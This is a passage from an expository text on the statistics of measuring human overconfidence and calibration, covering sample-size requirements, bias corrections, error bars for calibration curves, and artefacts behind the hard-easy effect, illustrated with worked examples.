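To tell a true hit rate of 80% from one of 90%, the tester needs far more than ten intervals. Suppose he wants to accuse a calibrated person at most 5% of the time and to catch a person with an 80% hit rate at least 80% of the time. (The chance of catching an error of a given size is the test's power.) Over *n* independent intervals, the calibrated person's observed hit rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*) = 0.3/√*n*, and the other person's has one of 0.4/√*n*. On a normal curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and 80% fall below a point 0.842 standard deviations above it. The cut-off must therefore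 lie 1.645 × 0.3/√*n* below 0.90 and 0.842 × 0.4/√*n* above 0.80. These two distances add up to the gap of 0.10:

(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/√*n* = 0.10

So √*n* is 8.30, and *n* is about 69.

This is an approximation, because hits come in whole numbers. If 57 or fewer hits out of 69 intervals counts as overconfidence, the exact chance of misclassifying a calibrated person as overconfident is 4.0%, and the exact power is 75%. With 78 intervals and a cut-off of 65 hits, the chance is 4.5% and the power is 81%. The same formula gives 20 intervals for a true hit rate of 70% and about 250 for one of 85%. Halving the gap from 10 percentage points to 5 therefore makes the test nearly four times as long.

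### Testing the over/underconfidence score

Ruth's 200 two-choice answers had a mean confidence of 78%, so a calibrated person with the same confidence ratings would get 156 right on average. Ruth got 140. To judge whether 16 is a large shortfall, the tester needs to know how much the number correct varies by luck. An answer given with confidence *f* adds *f*(1 − *f*) to the variance of that number. The total is 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.21 + 60 × 0.09 + 40 × 0 = 28, and the standard deviation is √28 = 5.3. Ruth's score is therefore *z* = 16/5.3 = 3.0 standard deviations below average for a calibrated person, who would do that badly about once in 800 tests.

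Suppose Ruth had answered only 20 questions, with the same mix of confidence ratings, and got 14 right. Her score would still be +0.08. But she would have expected 15.6 correct answers with a standard deviation of 1.7, so *z* is only about 1.0, and a calibrated person would do that badly about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a score of +0.08 in someone like Ruth, the tester needs about 150 answers, or about 400 for a score of +0.05.

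The tester can also put a margin of error around the score without assuming that Ruth is calibrated. For each answer, he takes her confidence and subtracts 1 if she was right or 0 if she was wrong. The 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the standard error of their mean is 0.45/√200 = 0.032, and the 95% confidence interval for her score is about +0.02 to +0.14. The interval is more informative than *z* because it shows that her overconfidence could be trivial or nearly twice what the test found.

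The answers Ruth gave with 100% confidence need separate treatment because they add nothing to the variance, since a calibrated person who says 100% is never wrong. If 100% is taken literally, a single wrong answer at that level proves that she is miscalibrated, even in the 20-question test, where *z* is only 1.0. Few testers would rely on that, since Ruth may have said 100% when she meant "nearly certain". It is better to test the other 160 answers on their own. She expected to get 116 of them right and got 106, which gives a *z* of 1.9. For the 40 certain answers, the tester can try lower probabilities that she might have meant. If she meant 99%, the chance of six or more errors is about three in a million. If she meant 95%, it is 1.4%, so even generous rounding does not explain her errors well.

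Researchers sometimes classify individuals on much less evidence than this. *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a survey of knowledge about agriculture, sorted 2,022 people by their scores on nine statements each. It put 51.7% of them in the overconfident categories, about 29% in the underconfident ones and nearly a fifth within five points of zero, which counts as acceptably calibrated. If everyone in such a survey were perfectly calibrated and 75% sure of every answer, someone with seven correct answers out of nine would score −0.03 and count as acceptably calibrated, but someone with six would score +0.08 and count as overconfident. By luck alone, 40% of these people would be classified as overconfident, 30% as underconfident and 30% as acceptably calibrated. The real respondents did not all say 75%, but the comparison shows that perfectly calibrated people who give nine answers each can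 be spread across the categories almost as widely as the survey's respondents were. Luck affects the average over all 2,022 people far less.

### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Luck is as likely to lower a calibrated person's over/underconfidence score as to raise it, but it can only raise her calibration index, because a gap between her confidence and her accuracy in either direction adds to the index.

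The size of this bias is easy to work out. Suppose a calibrated person gives 60 of her 200 answers at 70%. The expected squared gap at that level is 0.7 × 0.3/60. The index gives the level a weight of 60/200, so the 60s cancel and the level contributes 0.21/200. The same happens at every level, so for a perfectly calibrated person:

Expected calibration index = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(1 − *f*)

The sum has one term for each confidence level Ruth used. For her four levels, it is (0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09 + 0)/200 = 0.00275, about a fifth of her actual index of 0.0125. With 20 answers at the same levels, it is 0.0275, so a perfectly calibrated person who answered 20 questions would, on average, have an index more than twice Ruth's.

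Using more levels increases the bias. A calibrated person who uses all six levels from 50% to 100% has an expected index of 0.00475 over 200 questions and 0.019 over 50. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's limit of 0.010 for being "pretty well calibrated" made sense for their 200 questions, but on a 50-question test a perfectly calibrated person would on average exceed it.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proved that no decomposition can remove the bias completely, and proposed one that reduces it. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out their formula. In the notation used for Murphy's decomposition, the tester subtracts this amount from the calibration index:

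(1/*N*) Σ *c*(1 − *c*) × *n*/(*n* − 1)

For Ruth this correction is 0.0040, which lowers her index from 0.0125 to 0.0085 and her typical gap from 11 percentage points to 9. It is larger than 0.00275 because it is calculated from the proportions she got right, without assuming she is calibrated. In a small sample the correction can exceed the index and make the result negative, which is impossible for the true index.

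Resolution needs a similar correction, which lowers Ruth's from 0.0105 to 0.0075. This affects how much she could gain by replacing her stated percentages with the proportions she got right. Doing so would have cut her Brier score to 0.1995, but those proportions partly reflect luck in the same answers. Bröcker showed in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that the uncorrected terms overstate what such relabelling can achieve. With the corrected terms, the best score Ruth could expect from relabelling is about 0.2035.

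Correcting the calibration index for bias does not remove its random variation. Siegert simulated a forecaster who used six probabilities. Five were accurate, but when the true chance was 55%, the forecaster said 100%. The forecaster's true calibration index was 0.034. In 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts, the ordinary index was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012, a difference small enough to be chance. Both versions had a standard deviation of about 0.012 between sets, nearly four times the ordinary index's average error.

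Indices that average the absolute gap instead of the squared gap have the same fault. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain why in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, which concerns models that predict medical outcomes. If the true gap is small, the estimated gap will sometimes have the wrong sign, and taking its absolute value makes those estimates positive, which raises the average. In their illustration, a true gap of 1 percentage point is estimated at 2.5 points on average, while a true gap of 4.5 is estimated at 4.7. The bias is greater in smaller groups, so if a researcher tests 400 men and 40 women who are equally well calibrated, the women will tend to look worse calibrated.

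One of their corrections finds the true gap that would, on average, produce the observed gap. A true gap of zero produces an average apparent gap of 0.8 standard errors, which is 6.3 points at 50% confidence, where Ruth gave 40 answers. Her observed gap there was 5 points, so the correction reduces it to zero. It reduces her 5-point gap at 70% to about 1 point and leaves the 15-point gaps at 90% and 100% almost unchanged. In simulations, Sadatsafavi and colleagues removed the most bias with a version that shrinks the whole curve by a single factor, though it made estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

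### Error bars for a calibration curve

A calibration curve should also show how far luck could have moved each point. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed consistency bars, which show where the points would probably fall if the person were perfectly calibrated. To draw them for Ruth, a computer keeps her 200 confidence ratings and randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using her stated confidence as the probability that it is right. It calculates the proportion correct at each confidence level, repeats the process thousands of times, and draws a bar at each level covering the middle 95% of the results.

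| Stated confidence | Answers | 95% consistency bar | Ruth's proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 35% to 65% | 55% |
| 70% | 60 | 58% to 82% | 65% |
| 90% | 60 | 82% to 97% | 75% |
| 100% | 40 | 100% only | 85% |

Ruth's points at 50% and 70% are well inside their bars, so the slight underconfidence at 50% and slight overconfidence at 70% could be chance. The evidence of miscalibration comes from the top two levels. If she had given only six answers at 90%, that bar would have run from 67% to 100%, and getting 75% right would have been unremarkable.

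On a curve with ten points, even a perfectly calibrated person has up to a 40% chance of having at least one point outside its 95% bar, so the tester should not assume that every such point shows miscalibration.

Consistency bars are easy to confuse with confidence intervals. A consistency bar is drawn around the diagonal and shows the range of results to expect if Ruth were calibrated. A reader who wants to know how much to discount her next 90% judgement needs the confidence interval, which is drawn around the observed point and shows where her true accuracy may lie. For her 90% judgements, it runs from about 63% to 84%.

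Both kinds of bar still depend on how the tester groups the answers. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups and got three very different curves. They recommend using the data to set the groups, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

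The procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Suppose Tom gives ten answers at each of four levels and gets 6 right at 60%, 9 at 70%, 7 at 80% and 9 at 90%. His accuracy drops between 70% and 80%, so the algorithm merges those two levels, giving 16 right out of 20, or 80%. The sequence is now 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%, which never falls, so the algorithm stops. It would have formed the groups in the same way if Tom had written 70.1%, 70.2% and so on. Two researchers with the same data will always draw the same curve. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) names a free software package, reliabilitydiag, that draws these curves with their consistency bands.

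In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their curves were closer to the true curve than grouped ones at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat, where using very few fixed groups did slightly better. This exception matters to psychologists because people's curves can be nearly flat on questions they know little about.

Because the method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, it would show Yates's market analyst, whose forecasts were perfectly informative but backwards, as a flat line with no discrimination. A tester should therefore look at the raw proportions before smoothing them. The method also does not correct for small samples. Ruth's accuracy already rises with her confidence, so the algorithm leaves her four levels unchanged and returns the same index of 0.0125, with the same upward bias.

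### A hundred people and ten questions

Since few people will sit through hundreds of questions, researchers usually combine answers from many people. If 100 people each answer the same ten questions, the researchers have 1,000 answers, but much less information than 1,000 independent answers would give. If one of the ten is the question about New York and Rome, asking another 100 people will mostly show again that it is misleading.

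The more strongly two people's results on the same question are correlated, the more information is lost. If *m* people answer each question and the correlation is *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be with independent answers. This factor is called the design effect. If 100 people each answer ten questions and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so their 1,000 answers are worth about 1,000/10.9 = 92 independent ones. Recruiting 10,000 people instead of 100 would raise this only to 99.9, while asking the original 100 people ten more questions would double it to 183.

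Answers from the same person are also correlated, because some people are generally more overconfident than others. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) gives an example from a study of witnesses to a supermarket robbery. Of their statements, 61% were correct at low confidence, 71% at medium confidence and 85% at high confidence. The Council calculated standard errors as if the 573 statements came from 573 participants, but noted that they apparently came from nine witnesses. If statements by the same witness had a correlation of just 0.05, the 573 statements would give about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the standard errors should be about twice as large.

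A tester should therefore treat both the people and the questions as samples. For *P* people who all answer the same *Q* questions, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision is:

1 / [*a*/*P* + *b*/*Q* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/(*PQ*)]

Here *a* is the correlation between two answers by the same person, and *b* is the correlation between two people's answers to the same question. The table compares five ways of collecting 1,000 answers when *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.1.

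| Design | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|
| 100 people, the same 10 questions | 88 |
| 50 people, the same 20 questions | 146 |
| 20 people, the same 50 questions | 187 |
| 10 people, the same 100 questions | 146 |
| 100 people, 10 different questions each | 690 |

The correlations are only illustrative, but the last design is much better than the others for any plausible values. A tester with a large pool of questions and a computer to draw from it has little reason to give everyone the same ten, unless he wants to compare individuals.

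A tester who has already used the same questions for everyone can still calculate a realistic margin of error. Suppose 100 people answered ten questions and their mean score is +0.08. The tester calculates a score for each person and finds that these have a standard deviation of 0.17, which gives a standard error of 0.17/√100 = 0.017. He also calculates a score for each question, averaged over all 100 people, and finds that these have a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives a standard error of 0.15/√10 = 0.047. The combined standard error is √(0.017² + 0.047²) = 0.050. This is slightly too large, because it counts some of the random variation twice. With only ten questions, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors each way, so it runs from −0.03 to +0.19.

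If he had treated only the people as a sample, he would have reported an interval of +0.05 to +0.11 and declared the result highly significant. That interval would be right for other people answering those ten questions. To draw a conclusion about general knowledge, he needs the wider interval, which is meaningful only if he drew the questions from a defined population. When some people have skipped questions or answered different ones, he can account for both sources of variation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much people and questions each vary.

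### Does reliability level off at fifty answers?

Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, found that the reliability of a person's average confidence levelled off after roughly 50 trials, whatever the design of the task. They repeatedly drew samples of trials from 103 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in the Confidence Database, a collection of experiments in which people made choices and rated how sure they were.

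*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports data from 3,388 people who rated their confidence in a computer game. The correlation between mean confidence in one half of the trials and mean confidence in the other reached 0.90 with 40 trials and 0.97 with all 100.

Reliability in this sense measures whether people keep the same order, so it doesn't show that 50 answers are enough to measure overconfidence. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* explains that, for cognitive tasks in general, researchers split each person's trials into two batches, score both, and correlate the scores across people. If Ruth averages 80% confidence in both batches and Tom averages 65%, their confidence is reliable, whether or not either of them is right that often.

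Overconfidence also depends on accuracy, which Bouleau and colleagues found less stable than confidence. With 50 answers like Ruth's, the over/underconfidence score has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so a tester could know her typical confidence quite precisely and still be unable to tell whether she is overconfident.

Measuring discrimination also takes more trials than measuring average confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures of discrimination. With at least 100 trials, two halves of the same data agreed well on every measure, with correlations above 0.83. But most of the measures had poor test–retest reliability, meaning that people's results on one occasion did not predict their results on another very well. For this reason, Bouleau and colleagues describe their own figures as an upper bound and leave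 open whether the tasks capture a lasting characteristic of the person. Finding out requires testing the same people again on another day, however long the first session was.

### Two hundred answers at every confidence level

An often-repeated rule is that calibration curves need 200 answers at each confidence level. Martín-Luengo and colleagues cite earlier work by Juslin's group for it.

The rule gives fairly precise estimates. If 75% of 200 independent answers are correct, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031, and the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points. That is enough to show that someone who says 90% but is right 75% of the time is overconfident. Telling 90% from 87% with 80% power would take about 800 answers. Detecting a gap of 15 points, like Ruth's at 90%, takes only about 35.

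Two hundred answers per level is therefore a reasonable target for a published curve, though it is not a sharp threshold. A half-range test with six levels would need at least 1,200 answers to reach it, and in practice many more, because people rarely use some levels and the tester cannot make them choose a particular one, such as 60%.

Eyewitness researchers find the target especially hard to reach because each witness usually makes one identification. The National Research Council examined a 1996 experiment by Juslin, Olsson and Winman that had only 7 to 45 answers at each of its ten confidence levels, even after combining two conditions. The researchers merged neighbouring levels to get five points. The Council estimated that 23% of the 25 answers at the lowest point were correct, with a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, and 89% of the 88 answers at the highest, with a standard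 error of 3.4. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes a study in which researchers had to merge the levels into three. The lowest covered 0% to 60% confidence and still contained only nine people. With so few, the standard error can be as large as 17 points, and the group is so broad that the curve gives almost no information about unsure witnesses.

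A large number of answers can also make a result seem more general than it is. If 200 witnesses at each level all watched the same staged crime and saw the same line-up, the study has only one question. Its curve may be very precise for that crime, but the curve could be different for a crime whose culprit looks more like the other people in the line-up.

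## Why hard questions seem to produce overconfidence

*Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1977) gave the hard-easy effect its classic form. The study used half-range tasks, including the nearly impossible ones with children's sketches and stock charts, on which people performed at about chance. The 92 people who judged 12 sketches were still 68% confident on average, an overconfidence score of +0.15. The 63 who judged 12 stocks were 65% confident, a score of +0.18. On more familiar topics, overconfidence shrank as the proportion of correct answers rose. Juslin and colleagues put its disappearance at about 75% correct, and people were underconfident on easier sets.

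The natural explanation for the hard-easy effect is that people don't notice how hard a task is, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy. By 1997 Keren was listing the effect and overconfidence as the field's two major findings. The effect also underlies Griffin and Tversky's objection to randomly drawn questions.

Juslin and colleagues argued that the effect would appear even in people with no bias. They identified three causes: the ends of the confidence scale, an error that affects both axes of the usual graph, and regression to the mean.

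### The ends of the scale

Suppose Ruth's private sense of confidence is always right, but the number she writes down differs from it by a random amount, called response error, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

Suppose a person makes random errors when she reports how confident she feels. On a set of questions about which she knows nothing, she feels 50% sure of every answer and gets half of them right. When the error is upward, she writes 60% or 70%. When it is downward, she still writes 50%, because that is the lowest point on the scale. Her mean confidence is therefore about 56%, and her overconfidence score is +0.06. On a set where she knows every answer, errors can only lower the confidence she reports, so her mean confidence is about 94% and her score is −0.06. On a set where she always feels 75% sure, upward and downward errors cancel and her score is zero.

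If we plot Ruth's score against her proportion correct, the line falls from +0.06 at 50% correct to −0.06 at 100%, a slope of about −0.23. This negative slope is the hard-easy effect, and Ruth shows it even though she judges every question perfectly.

The slope is steepest for people who ignore the questions when they state their confidence. Someone who writes random numbers between 50% and 100% has a mean confidence of 75% on every set. She scores +0.20 if she gets 55% right and −0.20 if she gets 95% right, so her slope is −1. A person who made no response errors would have a slope of zero, and most people presumably fall between the two.

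Response error also tilts the calibration curve. People sometimes mark an answer 50% when they feel surer than that, so more than half of the answers marked 50% are right. They also mark some answers 100% when they feel less sure, so not all of those are right. Juslin and colleagues found this tilt in almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory at Uppsala. On a full-range scale, the same tilt looks like overconfidence at both ends, and a tester can't distinguish response error from overconfidence using the curve alone.

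### The same error on both axes

Now suppose that Ruth makes no response errors at all. The tester gives her four sets of questions of exactly the same difficulty. In the long run she would get 75% right on each, and her mean confidence is 75% on each. But the sets are of limited length, and luck moves her results by 5 points. Juslin and colleagues use this example:

| Set | Long-run accuracy | Luck | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Score |
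|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

The "hard" sets show overconfidence and the "easy" sets show underconfidence. The slope and the correlation are both −1, although Ruth has no bias and the sets are equally hard. This happens because the proportion correct is on the horizontal axis and is also subtracted from confidence to give the score on the vertical axis. Bad luck on a set therefore moves its point left and up, and good luck moves it right and down. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

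In real data, mean confidence also varies by chance, which weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. Proportion correct usually varies more by chance, because a few extra misleading questions change how many answers are right much more than how sure people feel. When Juslin and colleagues plotted the score against mean confidence instead of proportion correct, the slope was not reliably different from zero for either selected or representative questions. The selected sets showed roughly the same overconfidence whether people were sure or unsure.

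Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), worked out exactly when the effect must appear. If *d* is the proportion correct on a test and *f* is mean confidence, the score is *f* − *d*, and its covariance with *d* is:

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

The effect appears whenever the standard deviation of confidence across tests, multiplied by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, this condition is met whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

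Merkle then considered people whose underlying confidence is right for every item but who make response errors. If their underlying confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, they show the effect unless the variance of those errors exceeds 0.167. Estimates of that variance from real data range from 0.015 to 0.03. At realistic levels of error, the effect disappeared only when Merkle assumed tests on which people were certain of nearly every answer. A student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes will also show the effect, because her confidence is unrelated to the questions. Merkle concludes that we can't infer from the presence of the effect how good a judge is or how people arrive at their confidence.

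That conclusion is about whether there is an effect, and the size of the effect can still be informative. In Merkle's derivation, all the tests draw their questions from the same distribution, so they differ in difficulty only by luck. Suppose instead that the tests' true difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that Ruth's confidence follows it perfectly. With 50 questions per test, luck alone gives her a slope of about −0.25. With 500 questions per test, the slope is only about −0.03. A steep slope across long tests would therefore need another explanation.

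Reversals of the effect are also weak evidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed to four cases, in two studies, in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests. Merkle replies that such pairs can occur by chance even when overconfidence clearly falls overall as tests get easier.

### Regression to the mean

Longer tests reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. Suppose that, across many topics, Ruth's accuracy and mean confidence each average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.5.

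On topics where she gets 55% right, her accuracy is two standard deviations below average. Because the correlation between accuracy and confidence is 0.5, her expected confidence is only one standard deviation below average, at 65%, so she is overconfident by 10 points. On topics where she gets 95% right, her expected confidence is 85%, so she is underconfident by 10 points.

The pattern reverses if the tester sorts the topics by confidence. Where the test-taker's mean confidence is 65%, her expected accuracy is 70%, so she looks underconfident. Where it is 85%, her expected accuracy is 80%, so she looks overconfident. Depending on how the topics are sorted, the tester could conclude that the test-taker is overconfident when questions are hard or when she feels sure.

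Juslin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the imperfect correlation. One is measurement error, which would average out if Ruth answered enough questions. The other is that some topics make her surer than she should be, while others make her less sure. In that case, she would be overconfident on the same hard topics if she answered new questions about them, so the effect is real in the sense that it recurs. But it doesn't follow that difficulty impairs her judgement. One common explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memories for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen. For this to explain the effect of difficulty, people would have to start searching for evidence against their answer once a set is easy enough for them to get more than 75% right, which Juslin and colleagues doubt.

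### How one data set shows both over- and underconfidence

Before 1994, two research traditions had reached opposite conclusions about people's probability judgements. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions could calculate the objective probability for each judgement. They averaged people's answers at each objective probability and found them too cautious. Calibration researchers instead grouped answers by stated confidence and found them too bold. In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data.

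A small example shows how this can happen. Ruth looks at 300 bags of balls. In 100 of the bags 10% of the balls are red, in another 100 50% are red, and in the last 100 90% are red. For each bag, she writes down the probability that a ball drawn at random will be red. She judges every bag correctly, but she sometimes writes the wrong answer. When the correct answer is 50%, she has a 30% chance of writing 90% and a 30% chance of writing 10%. When it is 10% or 90%, she has a 30% chance of writing 50%.

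| Red balls in the bag | She says 10% | She says 50% | She says 90% | Her mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 bags | 30 bags | 0 bags | 22% |
| 50% | 30 bags | 40 bags | 30 bags | 50% |
| 90% | 0 bags | 30 bags | 70 bags | 78% |
| How often the ball is red | 22% | 50% | 78% | |

For the bags with 90% red balls, Ruth's answers average 78%, so she looks underconfident. But among the bags for which she says 90%, the ball is red only 78% of the time, so she looks overconfident. Both figures are correct, but her only errors were in what she wrote down, not in her judgement.

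Like the opinion-revision researchers, a researcher who sorts question sets by the proportion correct is grouping judgements by an objective measure and asking how confident people were. Random error pulls their mean confidence towards the middle, so it comes out too low on easy sets and too high on hard ones. Erev and colleagues suggested that error might explain part of the overconfidence in earlier studies, but they did not show that it explained all of it.

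### What remains after correction

Juslin and colleagues tried to remove the effects of the scale ends and of linear dependency from real data. They corrected only the representative samples from their own laboratory, 17 data sets in all, because they had the individual answers for those.

To correct for the ends of the scale, the researchers used a response-error model. It assumes that people know how reliable their cues are, but that a random error changes the number they report. Numbers pushed below 50% or above 100% are set to the nearest limit. The researchers chose the error variance that best reproduced the laboratory's calibration curve and the share of answers at each confidence level. This variance was 0.02, a standard deviation of 14 points, and the resulting curve closely fitted the real one. They then held the variance fixed and varied the difficulty of the questions in the model.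 Response error alone produced a slope of −0.22, which they subtracted from the data.

To correct for linear dependency, Juslin and colleagues used the split-sample method from *Overconfidence*, the 1999 study by Klayman, Soll and colleagues. They divided the questions in each of the 17 data sets into two halves, and used one half to measure how hard the set was and the other to measure overconfidence. If Ruth is unlucky in the first half, the set looks harder than it is, but her bad luck doesn't affect her score in the second half. Juslin and colleagues then swapped the halves and repeated the calculation, which gave them 34 points.

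| Data | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected samples, all laboratories | −0.72 | ±0.10 | 70% |
| Representative samples, all laboratories | −0.53 | ±0.15 | 58% |
| Representative samples, Uppsala | −0.63 | ±0.31 | 51% |
| Uppsala, corrected for scale ends | −0.41 | ±0.31 | 31% |
| Uppsala, corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 | 23% |
| Uppsala, corrected for both | −0.20 | ±0.27 | 6% |

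Each correction removes about a third of the original slope, and with both, the slope is no longer significantly different from zero. The fitted line predicts a score of +0.03 on a question set with 50% correct answers and −0.06 on one with 100% correct answers. Juslin and colleagues add that Klayman's group also no longer found a significant hard-easy effect after using the split-sample method on eight topics.

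These results show that much of the raw effect is an artefact, but some of it may be real. The interval around −0.20 runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the true slope could be nearly as steep as the uncorrected −0.53 for all representative samples. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 34 points come from only 17 data sets.

The split-sample method can also understate a real effect. Luck still affects the half that measures difficulty, which spreads the sets out along the horizontal axis and flattens the line. If the sets' true difficulty has a standard deviation of 7 points, and luck adds error with a standard deviation of 4, the measured slope will be 7²/(7² + 4²), or about 75%, of the real one. A real slope of −0.40 would then appear as −0.30.

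Juslin and colleagues urged caution about the final figure because they had "stacked the corrections on top of each other". Each correction rests on assumptions that are hard to check, and the errors may add up. They were more confident that each artefact is present to some degree and that either correction alone leaves only a modest effect. Olsson, who wrote the 2000 review with two colleagues, made a similar argument to business researchers in *Measuring overconfidence* (2014). He wrote that regression and other artefacts can explain many cases of apparent overconfidence, including some of the evidence used to blame overconfidence for failed start-ups.

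### Theories on which the effect is real

Some psychologists proposed reasons why people would truly misjudge hard questions. Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), distinguish the strength of evidence (how strikingly it points one way) from its weight (how reliable it is). They argue that people attend mainly to strength and allow too little for weight. Tversky's 1989 grant report, *Decision under Conflict*, already contains the main prediction that people will be overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

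For example, suppose Ruth knows that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. She sees five spins, all heads. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the coin favours heads is 88%. If she instead sees 19 heads in 33 spins, the probability is also 88%, because both samples have five more heads than tails. But five out of five looks much more impressive than 19 out of 33. In an experiment of this kind, Griffin and Tversky found that people were more confident after small, one-sided samples than after large, mixed ones that supported the conclusion equally well.

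On this theory, when a question is hard, people often have vivid impressions that are poor guides to the truth. A film and a few famous universities may give Ruth a strong sense of which of two American states has better schools. On an easy question, she may have a lot of reliable evidence, none of it striking.

Juslin and colleagues say that their results, if correct, refute the strength-and-weight model. That seems too strong, because the model doesn't need overconfidence to depend on difficulty itself. Strength and weight can vary while difficulty stays the same. For example, the two coin samples are equally informative, so the usual hard-easy artefacts can't explain why people would be surer of one than the other. But the corrected slopes do weaken the claim that neglect of weight explains the results of general-knowledge quizzes.

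William Ferrell and Paul McGoey proposed a different mechanism in 1980, usually called the decision variable partition model. Each question gives people a feeling of how strongly the evidence favours their answer. They divide the range of this feeling with a series of cut-offs and assign a confidence level to each part. Without feedback on their accuracy, they have no reason to move the cut-offs when the questions get harder or easier.

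If the feelings are normally distributed and Ruth has many fine cut-offs that suit sets on which she gets 75% right, her mean confidence on a set where she gets 60% right would be 72%, a score of +0.12. On a set where she gets 90% right, it would be 82%, a score of −0.08. Her confidence is lower on harder sets because hard questions produce fewer strong feelings, but it falls by less than her accuracy does.

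Merkle points out that any model that fits real data reasonably well will produce the effect, so the effect cannot show whether this model is right. But the model raises a problem for the response-error correction, which assumes that people's underlying confidence is well calibrated and therefore attributes any tilt in the calibration curve to random error. If misplaced cut-offs cause part of the tilt, the correction removes a real bias.

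Merkle, Winston Sieck and Trisha Van Zandt examined this possibility. By Merkle's account, they showed that a response-error model can closely reproduce data generated by the partition model, or by a model in which people give too little thought to the answer they rejected. They concluded that the usual estimates of error variance probably include systematic bias. The estimates look large. With a standard deviation of 14 points, someone who feels 80% sure would write a number below 66% or above 94% almost a third of the time. Olsson, Juslin and Winman defended the role of random error in a reply, but they too discussed how surprisingly large the estimate is.

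In 1997 Budescu, Wallsten and Wing Tung Au developed a way to test whether random error alone could account for apparent overconfidence. They modelled the random part of people's judgements, corrected for it, and found that some bias remained. The result is somewhat more convincing because Budescu and Wallsten had helped to make the original case for random error. However, Juslin and colleagues list the study among those that used difficult questions. It is therefore stronger evidence that random error doesn't fully explain overconfidence on hard questions than that people are overconfident in general.

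### A sensible judge who cannot see the difficulty

A person can also show the effect while making the best possible use of what she knows. Suppose that half of the questions on a test come from a topic where Ruth's cue is right 90% of the time, and half from one where it is right 60% of the time. She can't tell which topic is which, so she sensibly gives 75% confidence for every answer. She gets 75% right over the whole test and is perfectly calibrated. If the tester splits the test by topic, her score is +0.15 on the hard half and −0.15 on the easy half.

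Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, applied this idea to visual judgements. They modelled an experiment in which two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported whether the overall motion was left or right. The share of dots moving together varied at random between 0% and 51.2%, and the display's duration also varied. A correct answer earned a large drop of juice, and a wrong one earned nothing. On half the trials, the monkey could instead choose a smaller, guaranteed drop.

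The monkeys chose the certain reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, so they had some sense of when a trial was hard. When they declined it, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials where it was not available. In the model, an observer uses Bayes' theorem to combine what it sees with its past experience of how strong the motion tends to be, but it does not know the exact strength on the current trial. This observer produces the hard-easy effect with no bias in its reasoning. The monkeys' bets fitted the model well, but a bet shows only whether confidence was high enough to give up the certain reward for a chance at the larger one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such an observer is realistic, but weaker evidence of how overconfident the monkeys were.

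Dorst makes an argument that does not depend on any particular model of the mind. Someone who sorts answers by how often people got them right is using information those people did not have. In the extreme case, all of Ruth's wrong answers go in one group and all of her right answers in another. She will be overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, however sensible she was. Sorting sets of questions into hard and easy does the same thing to a lesser degree. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, a 2020 draft of the same argument, Dorst says that we should expect rational people to show versions of the hard-easy effect.

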